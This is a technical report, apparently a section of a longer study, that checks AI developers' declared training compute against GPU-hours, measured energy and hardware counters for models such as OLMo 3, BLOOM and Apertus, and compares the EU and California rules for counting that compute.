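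For Qwen 3.5 Plus, the full name in the table includes "397B-A17B", meaning 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active. Since the active parameter count (N) is public, a reliable count of training tokens would be enough for a 6ND estimate, at about 1.0e23 FLOP per trillion tokens. Checking that estimate against hardware use would also require a GPU-hours figure and a clear statement of what it covers.

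## OLMo and BLOOM: developers that measured power and counted development runs

OLMo 3, from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), is one of the releases that lost credit on compute disclosure. In May 2026, a separate paper supplied the missing GPU-hours for each stage of training, the electricity the chips drew, and the hours spent on experiments. Ai2 had published a similar study of its earlier OLMo models in 2025, and both studies followed the example of BLOOM, a 2022 model. Together, these projects provide the best public figures for measured power and development compute.

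### What Ai2 logged

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, covered models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. During each run, they recorded the power draw of the GPUs in one server more than once a second and multiplied it by the number of servers. The paper describes its totals as a lower bound because the log leaves out CPUs, memory and network equipment.

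In a sample from the start of OLMo 2 7B's training, the H100s drew over 600 W of their rated 700 W while training and just over 100 W whenever the system saved a checkpoint. A calculation from rated power, like Meta's for Llama 3.1, doesn't account for these drops or for the gap between actual and rated power during training.

The study gives the energy for each final run but not the GPU-hours. The last column below divides the energy by the 6ND count.

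| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Energy | Energy per 1e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 30 MWh | 17 MWh |
| OLMoE | 1 billion | 5 trillion | 54 MWh | 18 MWh |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 157 MWh | 9 MWh |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 230 MWh | 5 MWh |

The larger models needed less energy per FLOP, which fits the way implied MFU rose with size in the Llama family. (The 13B's true figure may be nearer 7 MWh, because its reported emissions correspond to about 288 MWh of electricity, not 230.)

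Energy use can also give a minimum for the missing GPU-hours. The 157 MWh reported for OLMo 2 7B seems to include Ai2's 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads, which leaves 131 MWh for the GPUs. The GPUs draw at most 700 W each, so they must have run for at least 187,000 GPU-hours, which puts the MFU at 25% or less. Ai2's development runs on 7B models averaged 607 W per GPU by the same calculation. At that power, the final run would have taken about 216,000 GPU-hours, with an MFU of 22%.

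The same arithmetic shows that the study's totals are inconsistent. Ai2 reports 1.65 million GPU-hours in total, including 680,000 for development, which leaves 970,000 for the final runs. Those runs used 913 MWh, an average of 941 W per GPU, but a 700 W chip with 20% overhead can use at most 840 W.

Two early 7B models probably explain the higher average. They account for 263 MWh, but Ai2 trained one of them on LUMI, an outside supercomputer, and the other's emissions per kWh are nearly twice those of Ai2's own clusters. If the GPU-hour total excludes both models, subtracting their energy lowers the average to 670 W, almost the same as the 675 W for development runs.

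### OLMo 3: from tokens to hours to energy

OLMo 3 allows a fuller check. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the training speed and the calendar, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give the GPU-hours and energy. For the 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining,

6 × 32e9 × 5.5e12 ≈ 1.06e24 FLOP

5.5e12 tokens ÷ 1,960 tokens per second ÷ 3,600 ≈ 779,000 GPU-hours

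At 1,960 tokens per second, the report's 41% MFU implies 207 billion FLOP per token, 8% more than 6ND gives. Attention could account for the difference.

| Pretraining | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| 6ND | 2.5e23 FLOP | 1.06e24 FLOP |
| GPU-hours needed at the reported speed | 214,000 | 779,000 |
| Published GPU-hours | 234,475 | 1,050,287 |
| Residual | 9% | 26% |
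| Implied MFU (BF16 peak) | 30% | 28% |
| GPU energy | 146 MWh | 681 MWh |
| Average power per GPU | 621 W | 649 W |

The length of the training run explains most of the 32B's residual. Ai2 trained the model for about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024, which comes to 977,000 GPU-hours including crashes and restarts. Training on the declared tokens at full speed would have taken only 80% of those GPU-hours, close to the 77% goodput that Reflection reported for Beam. The run's length doesn't account for another 73,000 GPU-hours, or 7% of the published total.

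Using energy as a third check requires the figure for the GPUs alone, but Morrison and colleagues publish an estimate for the whole data centre, 1,423 MWh for this stage. They multiplied the GPUs' energy by 1.74, a factor from Epoch AI, to cover the rest of the equipment, and by 1.2 to cover cooling and other overheads. Dividing by both factors gives the 681 MWh in the table.

At their full 700 W rating, the GPUs could have used at most 546 MWh in the 779,000 hours that the tokens required. The published energy is higher, which supports the longer run. It also suggests that the GPUs were busy for most of the remaining 271,000 hours. Even if they drew 700 W throughout the 779,000 hours, they must have averaged about 500 W in the remaining hours, far more than the roughly 100 W that Ai2 had recorded during checkpoints.

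Repeated or slow training steps could account for that. But Ai2 may have measured power during normal training and applied that reading to every hour, including restarts. The energy figure would then be the GPU-hours multiplied by a constant, so it couldn't be used to confirm them. The raw power log would show which happened.

During reinforcement learning, a part of OLMo 3's later training, some GPUs generate answers and others update the model. The published energy for the generating GPUs was clearly calculated, because before overheads it equals their GPU-hours times exactly 600 W. Morrison and colleagues describe that wattage as estimated.

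The GPUs that updated the model drew 130–220 W each because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. For the 32B reasoning model, these GPUs used 5.8 MWh over 27,400 GPU-hours. An outsider who assumed 600 W per GPU would infer 9,700 GPU-hours from that energy, about a third of the true number. Measured energy is therefore a good check on GPU-hours only when the type of work is known.

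### BLOOM: a rating and a measurement

BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that training took 1,082,990 A100 GPU-hours. The run lasted 118 days and used an average of 384 GPUs, which works out to within 1% of that total.

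They also report that training used 433,196 kWh, which is exactly the GPU-hours times the A100's 400 W rating. They couldn't track power in real time for the whole run, and they justify using the rating by noting that the GPUs were usually near 100% busy. But that percentage measures how much of the time a GPU had work to do, and a busy GPU can draw less than its rated power.

BLOOM's developers measured the cluster's power use in three states. Networking, storage and cooling used 27 kW with the servers off. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW.

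At 200 kW, the run would have used about 564 MWh. The study takes the 433 MWh from the rating and adds the 27 and 64 kW over the length of the run, for a total of 690 MWh. This counts some power twice, because a chip's rating already includes the power it draws when idle. The remaining 109 kW of the 200 kW is 284 W per GPU, but the study uses the full rating in its place. The double counting and any shortfall in actual power below the rating together inflate the total by 22%.

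These measurements also show a limit of checking GPU-hours against a site's electricity meter. The idle cluster drew 91 kW, so 100 days of training would use as much energy as 220 days of idling. An inspector would need power readings over time as well as the total energy used.

### Apertus: what the hours leave out

Apertus is a family of open models from a project led by two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74e24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours for the first 70-billion-parameter model, which implies an MFU of 32%. Unusually, the report states that its GPU-hour figure is too low, because it leaves out failures, downtime, loading the model and slow running early on.

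The developers estimate that, with everything set up, the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, 47% more than the published figure, and would lower the MFU to 21%. Their energy estimate of 5 GWh assumes 560 W per chip, which is consistent with 8.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing 5 GWh by the published 6 million GPU-hours instead gives 833 W per chip, above the centre's cap of 660 W.

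*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives a better record for the next version. The team trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens and logged every job, including 101 for the three main stages. At the speeds reported for each stage, training on those tokens would have taken about 1.0 million GPU-hours, but the log shows 1.5 million. The report attributes the gap to job startup, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures, but doesn't give the hours for each.

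The project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, and the logged pretraining runs for both model sizes took about 2 million of them. The other 7 million weren't all for development, because they also covered the final post-training runs and some unlogged pretraining.

### Counting the experiments

In Ai2's 2025 study, development took 813 runs and 459 MWh, which was half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. Later papers have misquoted this share. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites the study for the claim that additional training runs can make up at least half of the total footprint, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, by some of the same authors, puts development at about 50% of total compute.

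For OLMo 3 the share was far higher.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 0.06 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.30 million | 0.02 million | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 0.07 million | 0.002 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 0.12 million | 91.8% |
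| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82.2% |

Ai2 attributes the rise to the number of stages, since each one needs its own experiments. Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are large. The table leaves out another 4.9 million GPU-hours that Ai2 spent generating synthetic data on AMD chips, because those hours aren't comparable to the hours in the table. The final runs used 16% of the total estimated energy, which includes the synthetic data generation.

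Whether a run counts as development or final depends partly on the developer's choices. Ai2 fine-tuned the 32B at four learning rates and then merged two of the results. The accounts list two of these runs as final, and the other two presumably count as development. A developer that kept only one result would have counted three of the four runs as development, even though they used the same amount of compute.

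Ai2 calculated a cost of $2.75 million for the 32B reasoning model by multiplying 56 days on 1,024 GPUs by $2 per GPU-hour. That total therefore covers evaluation, the learning-rate trials and time lost to crashes as well as the final runs. It leaves out the earlier research, as did DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3.

BigScience counted 3.46 million GPU-hours across all experiments on its part of Jean Zay. The final BLOOM run used 37% of the energy, and *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model itself, reports the same share. A 104-billion-parameter model used 23%, a 1-billion-parameter model 14%, and evaluation 4%. Some of the smaller models were useful in their own right, and BigScience released several, but they still count here as work leading up to BLOOM.

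BLOOM's share also depends on the unit. It was 31% by GPU-hours, but most of the experiments ran on the older V100, which peaks at 125 TFLOP/s compared with the A100's 312. Weighting the hours by peak throughput raises BLOOM's share to about 51%.

### Estimating development compute from company accounts

No large commercial developer has published a breakdown like Ai2's, so Epoch AI uses spending figures instead. For OpenAI in 2024, it relied on press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. The documents date from September, so they include projections for the last quarter.

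By comparison, Epoch estimated that the final runs of models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost roughly $500 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 are 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days and $1.50–3 per GPU-hour, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges (the square root of each range's low end times its high end) gives about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion.

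The 9.6% result is therefore much less precise than it looks. The assumption about research costs matters less than the one about GPT-4.5. Spreading those costs over three years instead of two would lower the share to 8%.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu had firmer totals from the companies' filings before going public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with models released about three months later, since companies pay for compute before release. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, drawing the utilization and rental price at random 50,000 times. Every model in a draw shared the same two values, so an error in either shifts all the models' estimated costs in the same direction.

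MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train, with a range of $5–51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4–23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% could be too high because its spending figure covers only outside computing services, not hardware the company owns.

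### Why the ratio doesn't transfer

The table gives development compute as a multiple of the compute used in the final runs. For the companies, development compute includes all research compute outside the final runs. Noor is a family of Arabic models. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* estimates energy use from rated power.

| Developer or project | Development ÷ final runs | Measured in |
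|---|---|---|
| Noor | 0.3 | energy |
| OLMo models, 2025 study | 0.5 | energy |
| BLOOM | 1.7 | energy |
| MiniMax | 3.4 | dollars |
| OLMo 3 | 4.2 | energy |
| Z.ai | 7.1 | dollars |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.4 | dollars |

These multiples would put DeepSeek-V3's development compute between 0.7 million and 26 million GPU-hours, given its reported 2.788 million. Nathan Lambert's guess of two to four times the reported compute is near the middle of the table, but the table doesn't show that DeepSeek's actual multiple is.

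Morrison and colleagues treat the company estimates as corroboration because OLMo 3's 82.2% falls within the 77–90% range those estimates imply. The agreement is weaker than it seems, because Ai2 counted the work on one family of models, while a company's research budget also pays for basic research and models it never releases.

Whether a developer is leading or catching up also matters, because a company that is catching up can skip experiments whose results it has learned from others, or train on a leading model's outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs on a large scale, which would fit MiniMax's higher share for final runs. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

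Even a single developer's ratio can change quickly. Ai2's rose about eightfold between its two studies, as it moved to larger models and added stages of training. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers a year when research compute cost $5 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026.

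## Hardware counters compared with software-reported FLOP

Ai2 measured how much power its GPUs drew, but not how much arithmetic they did. NVIDIA came closer to measuring arithmetic in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), which compared readings from counters inside the chips with the MFU that training software reported for the same jobs. This is the closest public work to a reconciliation of declared and metered compute. The comparison uncovered two mistakes in the software's FLOP formulas, one of which made a job's figure almost three times too high.

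One motivation was that software figures were scarce. The team reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters and found that about 80% of the GPU-hours had no MFU figure, because engineers have to modify each training program before it can report one.

### What the counters record

A GPU does nearly all of a language model's arithmetic in its tensor cores, units built to multiply grids of numbers. One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. Pedersen and colleagues adjust this for the chip's clock speed and call the result overall FLOP utilization (OFU):

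OFU = tensor core activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

The adjustment matters because GPUs slow down to limit heat and power. In one long test on an H100, the clock speed averaged 1,352 MHz, while the chip's stated BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s is based on a clock speed of 1,830 MHz. Even if the tensor cores had been active the whole time, they would have reached only 74% of the peak.

Unlike MFU, OFU doesn't require information about the model or its tokens, so it is a useful check, but it doesn't count operations. NVIDIA's *Profiling* explains that an activity reading of 20% could mean a fifth of the chip's processors were busy all the time or all of them were busy a fifth of the time. An inspector also needs to know the number format to convert OFU into FLOP. On an H100, an OFU of 25% means about 247 TFLOP/s in BF16 but 495 TFLOP/s in FP8.

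Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on 3,500 individual matrix multiplications whose exact FLOP they knew. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and format, and OFU was usually too high. After they corrected for padding (explained below), at least 95% of the results for each chip and format had an error within 2 points.

### Agreement across 608 jobs

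The main test covered 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each, and all of them used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software.

MFU and OFU differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points for individual jobs, and by more than 20 points for 6.7% of jobs. Some software figures were too high and others too low, so the errors cancelled out and the averages nearly matched, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for OFU. An inspector who compared only the averages would have missed these errors.

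The correlation between MFU and OFU was 0.53, and it rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs affected by the two formula mistakes.

Hardware counters and software-reported figures agreed better for large jobs. In every size group from 768 GPUs upwards, the average difference was under 5 percentage points. But these jobs had low MFUs, so the differences were still about 2–12% of the reported figures, similar in size to some of the residuals in earlier sections.

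Pedersen and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that large differences consistently came from wrong formulas in the software rather than errors in OFU. After the exclusions, about 88 of the remaining jobs (16.7%) still differed by more than 10 points. The 48 jobs that ran on 16 GPUs differed by 12.2 points on average, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The study also isn't independent. NVIDIA made the chips, the counters and the training software, and its employees analysed the company's own jobs. The paper doesn't give the jobs' GPU-hours, so outsiders can't convert the percentages into total FLOP.

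### The two formula mistakes

The table includes a third case, which was more a difference of definition than a mistake.

| Job | MFU from software | OFU from counters | After correcting the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE model on 288 GPUs | 54.27% | 25.58% | MFU 18.45% |
| Hybrid model | 24.51% | 15.56% | MFU 17.8–18.0%, OFU 18.5–18.7% (later runs) |
| Image and video model on 256 GPUs | 26% | 34% | 33% |

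The 288-GPU job trained a 16-billion-parameter MoE model similar to DeepSeek's. The model represented each token with 2,048 numbers but compressed them to 512 before sending them to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula used 2,048 as the experts' input size, so it counted their matrices as four times larger than they were. The experts did most of the model's arithmetic, so the formula's total FLOP was 2.9 times too high.

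The false figure made the job seem one of the most efficient in the fleet. Such a figure was possible, since Korthikanti and colleagues had reached 54.2% with a much larger dense model. Using the 6ND rule with N counted from the weights would have avoided this mistake, because the smaller expert matrices contain fewer parameters.

The hybrid model had 8 billion parameters and combined attention layers, Mamba layers (an alternative to attention), ordinary dense layers and MoE layers. Megatron-LM's formula didn't support this mixture and counted every layer as if it contained both attention and a dense layer, which made the reported MFU 57.5% higher than the OFU. NVIDIA then changed the formula to count each kind of layer separately. In later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs, the two measures agreed within 3–4%, but this doesn't show that the original jobs would also have matched.

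For the 288-GPU job, correcting the formula moved the software figure from far above the counter's to 7.1 points below it, a difference equal to 27.9% of the OFU. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain this remaining difference.

Recomputation could account for most of the gap between 18.45% and the counter's 25.58%. Full recomputation adds a third to the arithmetic, which would raise 18.45% to 24.6%, and padding of 4% would then account for the rest. But the paper doesn't mention whether this job used recomputation, and the corrected formula may still be incomplete.

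### Why counters usually read higher

MFU covers only the FLOP the model requires (model FLOP), while a hardware counter reflects everything the chips execute (hardware FLOP), so the two can legitimately differ.

For the image and video model, the software had not counted the forward pass repeated during recomputation. Including it raised the utilization figure from 26% to 33%, close to the counter's 34%. By the usual definition, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% is the hardware FLOP utilization, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission as a fault in the formula. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explicitly excludes recomputation from its MFU, so a counter reading would be higher than Reflection's figure if Reflection used recomputation.

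Hardware counters reveal little about useful progress, as timings from Korthikanti and colleagues show. For a model of GPT-3's size, a training step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation, at an MFU of about 39%, and 13.75 seconds with their improved method, at an MFU of 51.4%. Hardware utilization was almost the same, at about 52% and 52.8%, because the slower version spent the extra time on repeated arithmetic.

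Padding also adds hardware FLOP. Tensor cores process matrices in fixed-size blocks called tiles. When a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the software fills the rest with zeros, and the chip multiplies those too. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests on square matrices at least 4,096 numbers wide, padding added 2–3% on average when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and about 5% when they weren't. For matrices under 512 wide, it could add more than 50%.

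Generating text can involve far more padding than training on it. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B generated text in small batches on an A100, the chip executed up to 64 times as many matrix FLOP as the model needed. A hardware counter could therefore record far more FLOP than a reinforcement learning run needed, because such runs generate text as well as train on it.

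An inspector could estimate the padding from the declared workload. Karfakis and colleagues built a model that predicts tile sizes and memory traffic, and compared its predictions with counter readings from 151 runs. The average error was 3.3% on A100s and 6.6% on H100s. These figures combine matrix FLOP with three measures of memory traffic, so the error for FLOP alone may differ.

The same number of operations also produces a higher activity reading in BF16 than in FP8, because BF16 is slower. NVIDIA saw this while training a model on 6,144 GB200 chips in a mixture of formats. When engineers switched to BF16 alone for debugging, the chips' throughput in TFLOP/s stayed roughly constant, but OFU rose.

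To compare OFU with MFU for that run, Pedersen and colleagues calculated a combined peak, weighted by the FLOP done in each format. (The earlier figure of 1,720 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 uses the same method.) With this peak, the two measures agreed within 1 point on average, and their averages for each of the run's 174 jobs had a correlation of 0.977.

The data cover 711 hours, or about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which is more than DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training. They would be a valuable public check on a large run, but NVIDIA published both measures only as percentages of the run's average MFU. Outsiders can see that the two measures rose and fell together, but can't calculate the FLOP from them.

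Calculating the combined peak also requires knowing how much work the chips did in each format. If a developer declared BF16 but secretly used FP8, its chips could do up to twice as much arithmetic at the same OFU.

### Checking a formula with a profiler

Nsight Compute is an NVIDIA profiler, a tool that examines a program as it runs. It can count the operations a GPU executes, but it slows the program down, so engineers use it for short tests, not whole training runs.

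In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) used a profiler to check a FLOP formula. They were testing training software on three supercomputers, and used the formula and the time per training step to calculate a rate of 1.423 billion billion FLOP per second on 6,144 H100s, or 23% of the BF16 peak. In what they describe as a small experiment, they confirmed that the formula matched the profiler's count, but they don't report how closely or for which model.

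Singh and colleagues call the result "model flops", but they also used recomputation in their training tests. If the profiler check used it too, a formula that matched must have counted the repeated arithmetic. The 23% would then be hardware utilization, and the MFU would be about 18% if recomputation was full. A formula checked against a chip can still be ambiguous if its definition doesn't make clear whether it counts recomputation.

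### Using power instead

Power measurements could offer another check, since an inspector can take them outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for chips that draw more power than their declared work needs. The comparison requires a way to predict power draw from the declared work.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, tested whether MFU could predict GPU power. They did nearly 3,000 single-GPU training runs on six types of GPU and fitted a straight line between MFU and power for each type. The average error was around 10%. It fell to around 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, though they measured this on the same runs they used for fitting.

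A 10% error in power means a much larger percentage error in FLOP. On the A100, each extra point of MFU added about 4.5 W. The chip drew an average of 307 W with the largest batches, so its 11% error is about 34 W, or 7.5 points of MFU. That is about a quarter of the actual MFU in those runs, which averaged only 28%.

Power draw stopped tracking the amount of arithmetic when the chip spent most of its time waiting for memory. With a batch of one, the A100's MFU was 0.4%, but it still drew 189 W. An inspector who relied on power alone could easily mistake slow, memory-limited work for a much larger amount of arithmetic. The tests also left out the communication between GPUs that a large training run needs.

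### Attaching a count to the finished model

Counters show how busy each chip was, but not which model the work contributed to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip to record this. The processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, stating how many FLOP had gone into it. Adding up the receipts would give the total FLOP used to produce the final weights.

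Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the same series, describe the accounting in more detail:

1. Each chip starts with its memory cleared, a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. The secure processor adds the chip's own FLOP to its count, using performance counters or another measurement.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, it also sends a list of every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
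4. The receiving chip adds any new entries to its own list. If both lists include the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

Recording each chip's FLOP in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000, and A would then count its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, the list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 MB.

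Data from outside the system needs separate treatment, because a developer could present the results of an earlier training run as ordinary data. The secure processor would record a digital fingerprint of the incoming data, and an auditor could later confirm that it matched data they had inspected. Another option is to delay large amounts of outside data. If each run had a limit of 1e26 FLOP and each restart required a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 1e27 FLOP by chaining runs.

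Such receipts would help with several disputes in earlier sections. A receipt for DeepSeek-V3 would separate its training from everything else the company ran on its chips. A receipt for Llama 4 Maverick would include the compute of its teacher model, Behemoth, because Behemoth's outputs would come with their own list of FLOP.

It wouldn't capture all development compute. An experiment that only helps a researcher choose a setting sends almost no data to the final run, so its FLOP needn't appear in the total. Petrie and Aarne also note that it might miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. To cover discarded work, an inspector would have to add up the receipts for every job, include idle time, and compare the total with the capacity of the whole data centre.

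The receipts would also need trustworthy measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that H100s already have FLOP counters, but that NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Even if the counters were secure, their total would include recomputation and padding, so it would normally be higher than a developer's 6ND figure. A rule limiting FLOP would have to specify which figure it applied to.

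## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. FLOP figures come from the 6ND rule unless marked otherwise, and both MFU columns use the BF16 peak. Residuals are based on the developer's reported throughput, or on the rate given in the table if the developer reported none.

| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Implied MFU | Reported MFU | Residual | Tests possible | Left out or unclear |
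|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 (declared) | 30.84 million | 35% | 38–43% | 14% | own figures; benchmark scores | hours not itemized |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2e23 | 1.46 million | 14% | none | 60% at the 405B's average rate | own figures | hours not itemized |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2e24 | 2.38 million | 26% | none | no throughput reported | own figures | its teacher, Behemoth |
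| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 3.29e24 | 2.664 million | 35% | 39% | about 0 | own figures; NVIDIA's speed tests | experiments, teacher, probably downtime |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | about 7.9e21, with generation | 101,000 | about 2% | none | 96% at V3's speed | own figures; an earlier outside estimate | V3-Base, experiments |
| OLMo 3 32B pretraining | 1.06e24 | 1.05 million | 28% | 41% | 26% | own figures, including power | experiments (published separately) |
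| Beam pretraining | 3.34e24 | 3.23 million | 13% | 21% | 29% at its average rate | own figures | reinforcement learning (published separately) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.6e23 if 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 million | 6% | none | 82% at 35% MFU | none in full | token count, stages covered |
| Grok 3 | 4.64e26 (Epoch AI) | none | 45% if the whole cluster ran for 120 days | none | no hours published | none | nearly everything |
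| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 (Epoch AI) | none | no hours published | none | no hours published | none | everything |

BLOOM isn't in the table because its figures were useful mainly for checking energy. None of the runs could be checked against an independent measurement, which was the third test.

Every MFU that a developer reported was higher than the implied MFU. For the three large runs whose hours seem to come from real cluster use (Llama 3.1 405B, OLMo 3 32B and Beam), the residual was 14–29%. A residual in that range is therefore normal, but a good deal of other work could go undetected within it.

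### Sorting the discrepancies by cause

The next table gives the largest discrepancy that each cause produced, as the ratio between the higher and lower figure.

| Cause | Largest ratio | Where it arose | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP formula | 2.9 | an NVIDIA job whose software miscounted the experts | recalculation |
| Peak and number format | 2 | DeepSeek-V3's MFU, 39% or 19% | stating the format |
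| Downtime | 1.5 | Apertus 70B, published hours against a realistic run | a job log |
| Training stages included | 3 | Beam, with and without reinforcement learning | stating the scope |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | 17 | Maverick, with and without a full Behemoth run | stating the scope |
| Development runs | 10 | OpenAI's 2024 spending, with and without research | stating the scope |
| The whole fleet | 157 | DeepSeek-V3 against a year's use of 50,000 GPUs | a log of every job |
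| Slow training | 27 | R1-Zero against V3's pretraining speed | a measured speed |

The first two causes are differences in arithmetic, which anyone who has the weights and knows the number format can correct without trusting the developer further. They seldom change the result by more than a factor of three, unless someone uses a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones, which would inflate V3's compute 18-fold.

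Differences in what the figures cover are much larger, and calculation can't resolve them because both figures may be right. They also caused most of the public arguments, including the one over DeepSeek's $5.6 million. A developer can explain in one sentence what a figure covers, but that doesn't establish whether the figure is true. Downtime is partly a difference in coverage too, since Apertus's developers deliberately left it out.

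Slow training is the hardest cause to deal with, because an outsider can't distinguish it from undeclared training without records from the cluster. Checking the token counts and the GPU-hours themselves also requires outside evidence.

### The EU's definition

Whether a teacher model belongs in the total depends on who needs the total and why, so the answer has to come from a written rule. The EU has the most detailed rule so far. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider has to notify the authorities, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

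The Commission has providers count training compute differently for two purposes. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission uses 1e23 FLOP as an indicator, providers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 1e25 FLOP threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

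The table compares this second definition with two others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, but does not give the Commission's views. The other definition is in SB 53, a California law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026.

| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
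|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | counts | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | counts | excluded if other models could reuse the data | not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | excluded | excluded | not mentioned |
| Training a teacher or reward model | excluded | excluded, unless the models train each other | not mentioned |
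| Training models merged into the final one | counts | counts, with a shared base counted once | not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | excluded | excluded | not mentioned |
| Recalculating activations to save memory | excluded | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Under one of these rules, when a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute for generating all 100 counts. Ai2 did four fine-tuning runs for OLMo 3 32B and merged two of them. Only those two would count under the EU definition.

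SB 53 covers models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The law doesn't set a counting method or margin of error, or require developers to publish the total. Of the models in the first table, only Grok 3 is clearly above the threshold, and that judgment depends on Epoch AI's estimate.

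### Methods and errors

Providers in the EU can calculate training compute from the model's architecture or from the hardware, and have to document their assumptions. Their best estimate should be accurate to within 30%. Operations count equally in every number format, so those in FP8 count in full.

The hardware formula multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed and the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". The European Commission doesn't define that percentage as MFU, so a provider could use the share of time its GPUs were busy. That share was nearly 100% for BLOOM, and using a figure that high could overstate a provider's compute by a factor of three while still following the formula.

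In one of the guidelines' examples, the two methods differ by a factor of about ten. "Model H" is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours, which matches Llama 3.2 1B. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission gets 6.5e23 FLOP from the GPU-hours. Meta reported at most 9 trillion training tokens, so the 6ND rule gives at most 6.6e22. The model therefore exceeds the 1e23 threshold in the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model under the first method but not the second.

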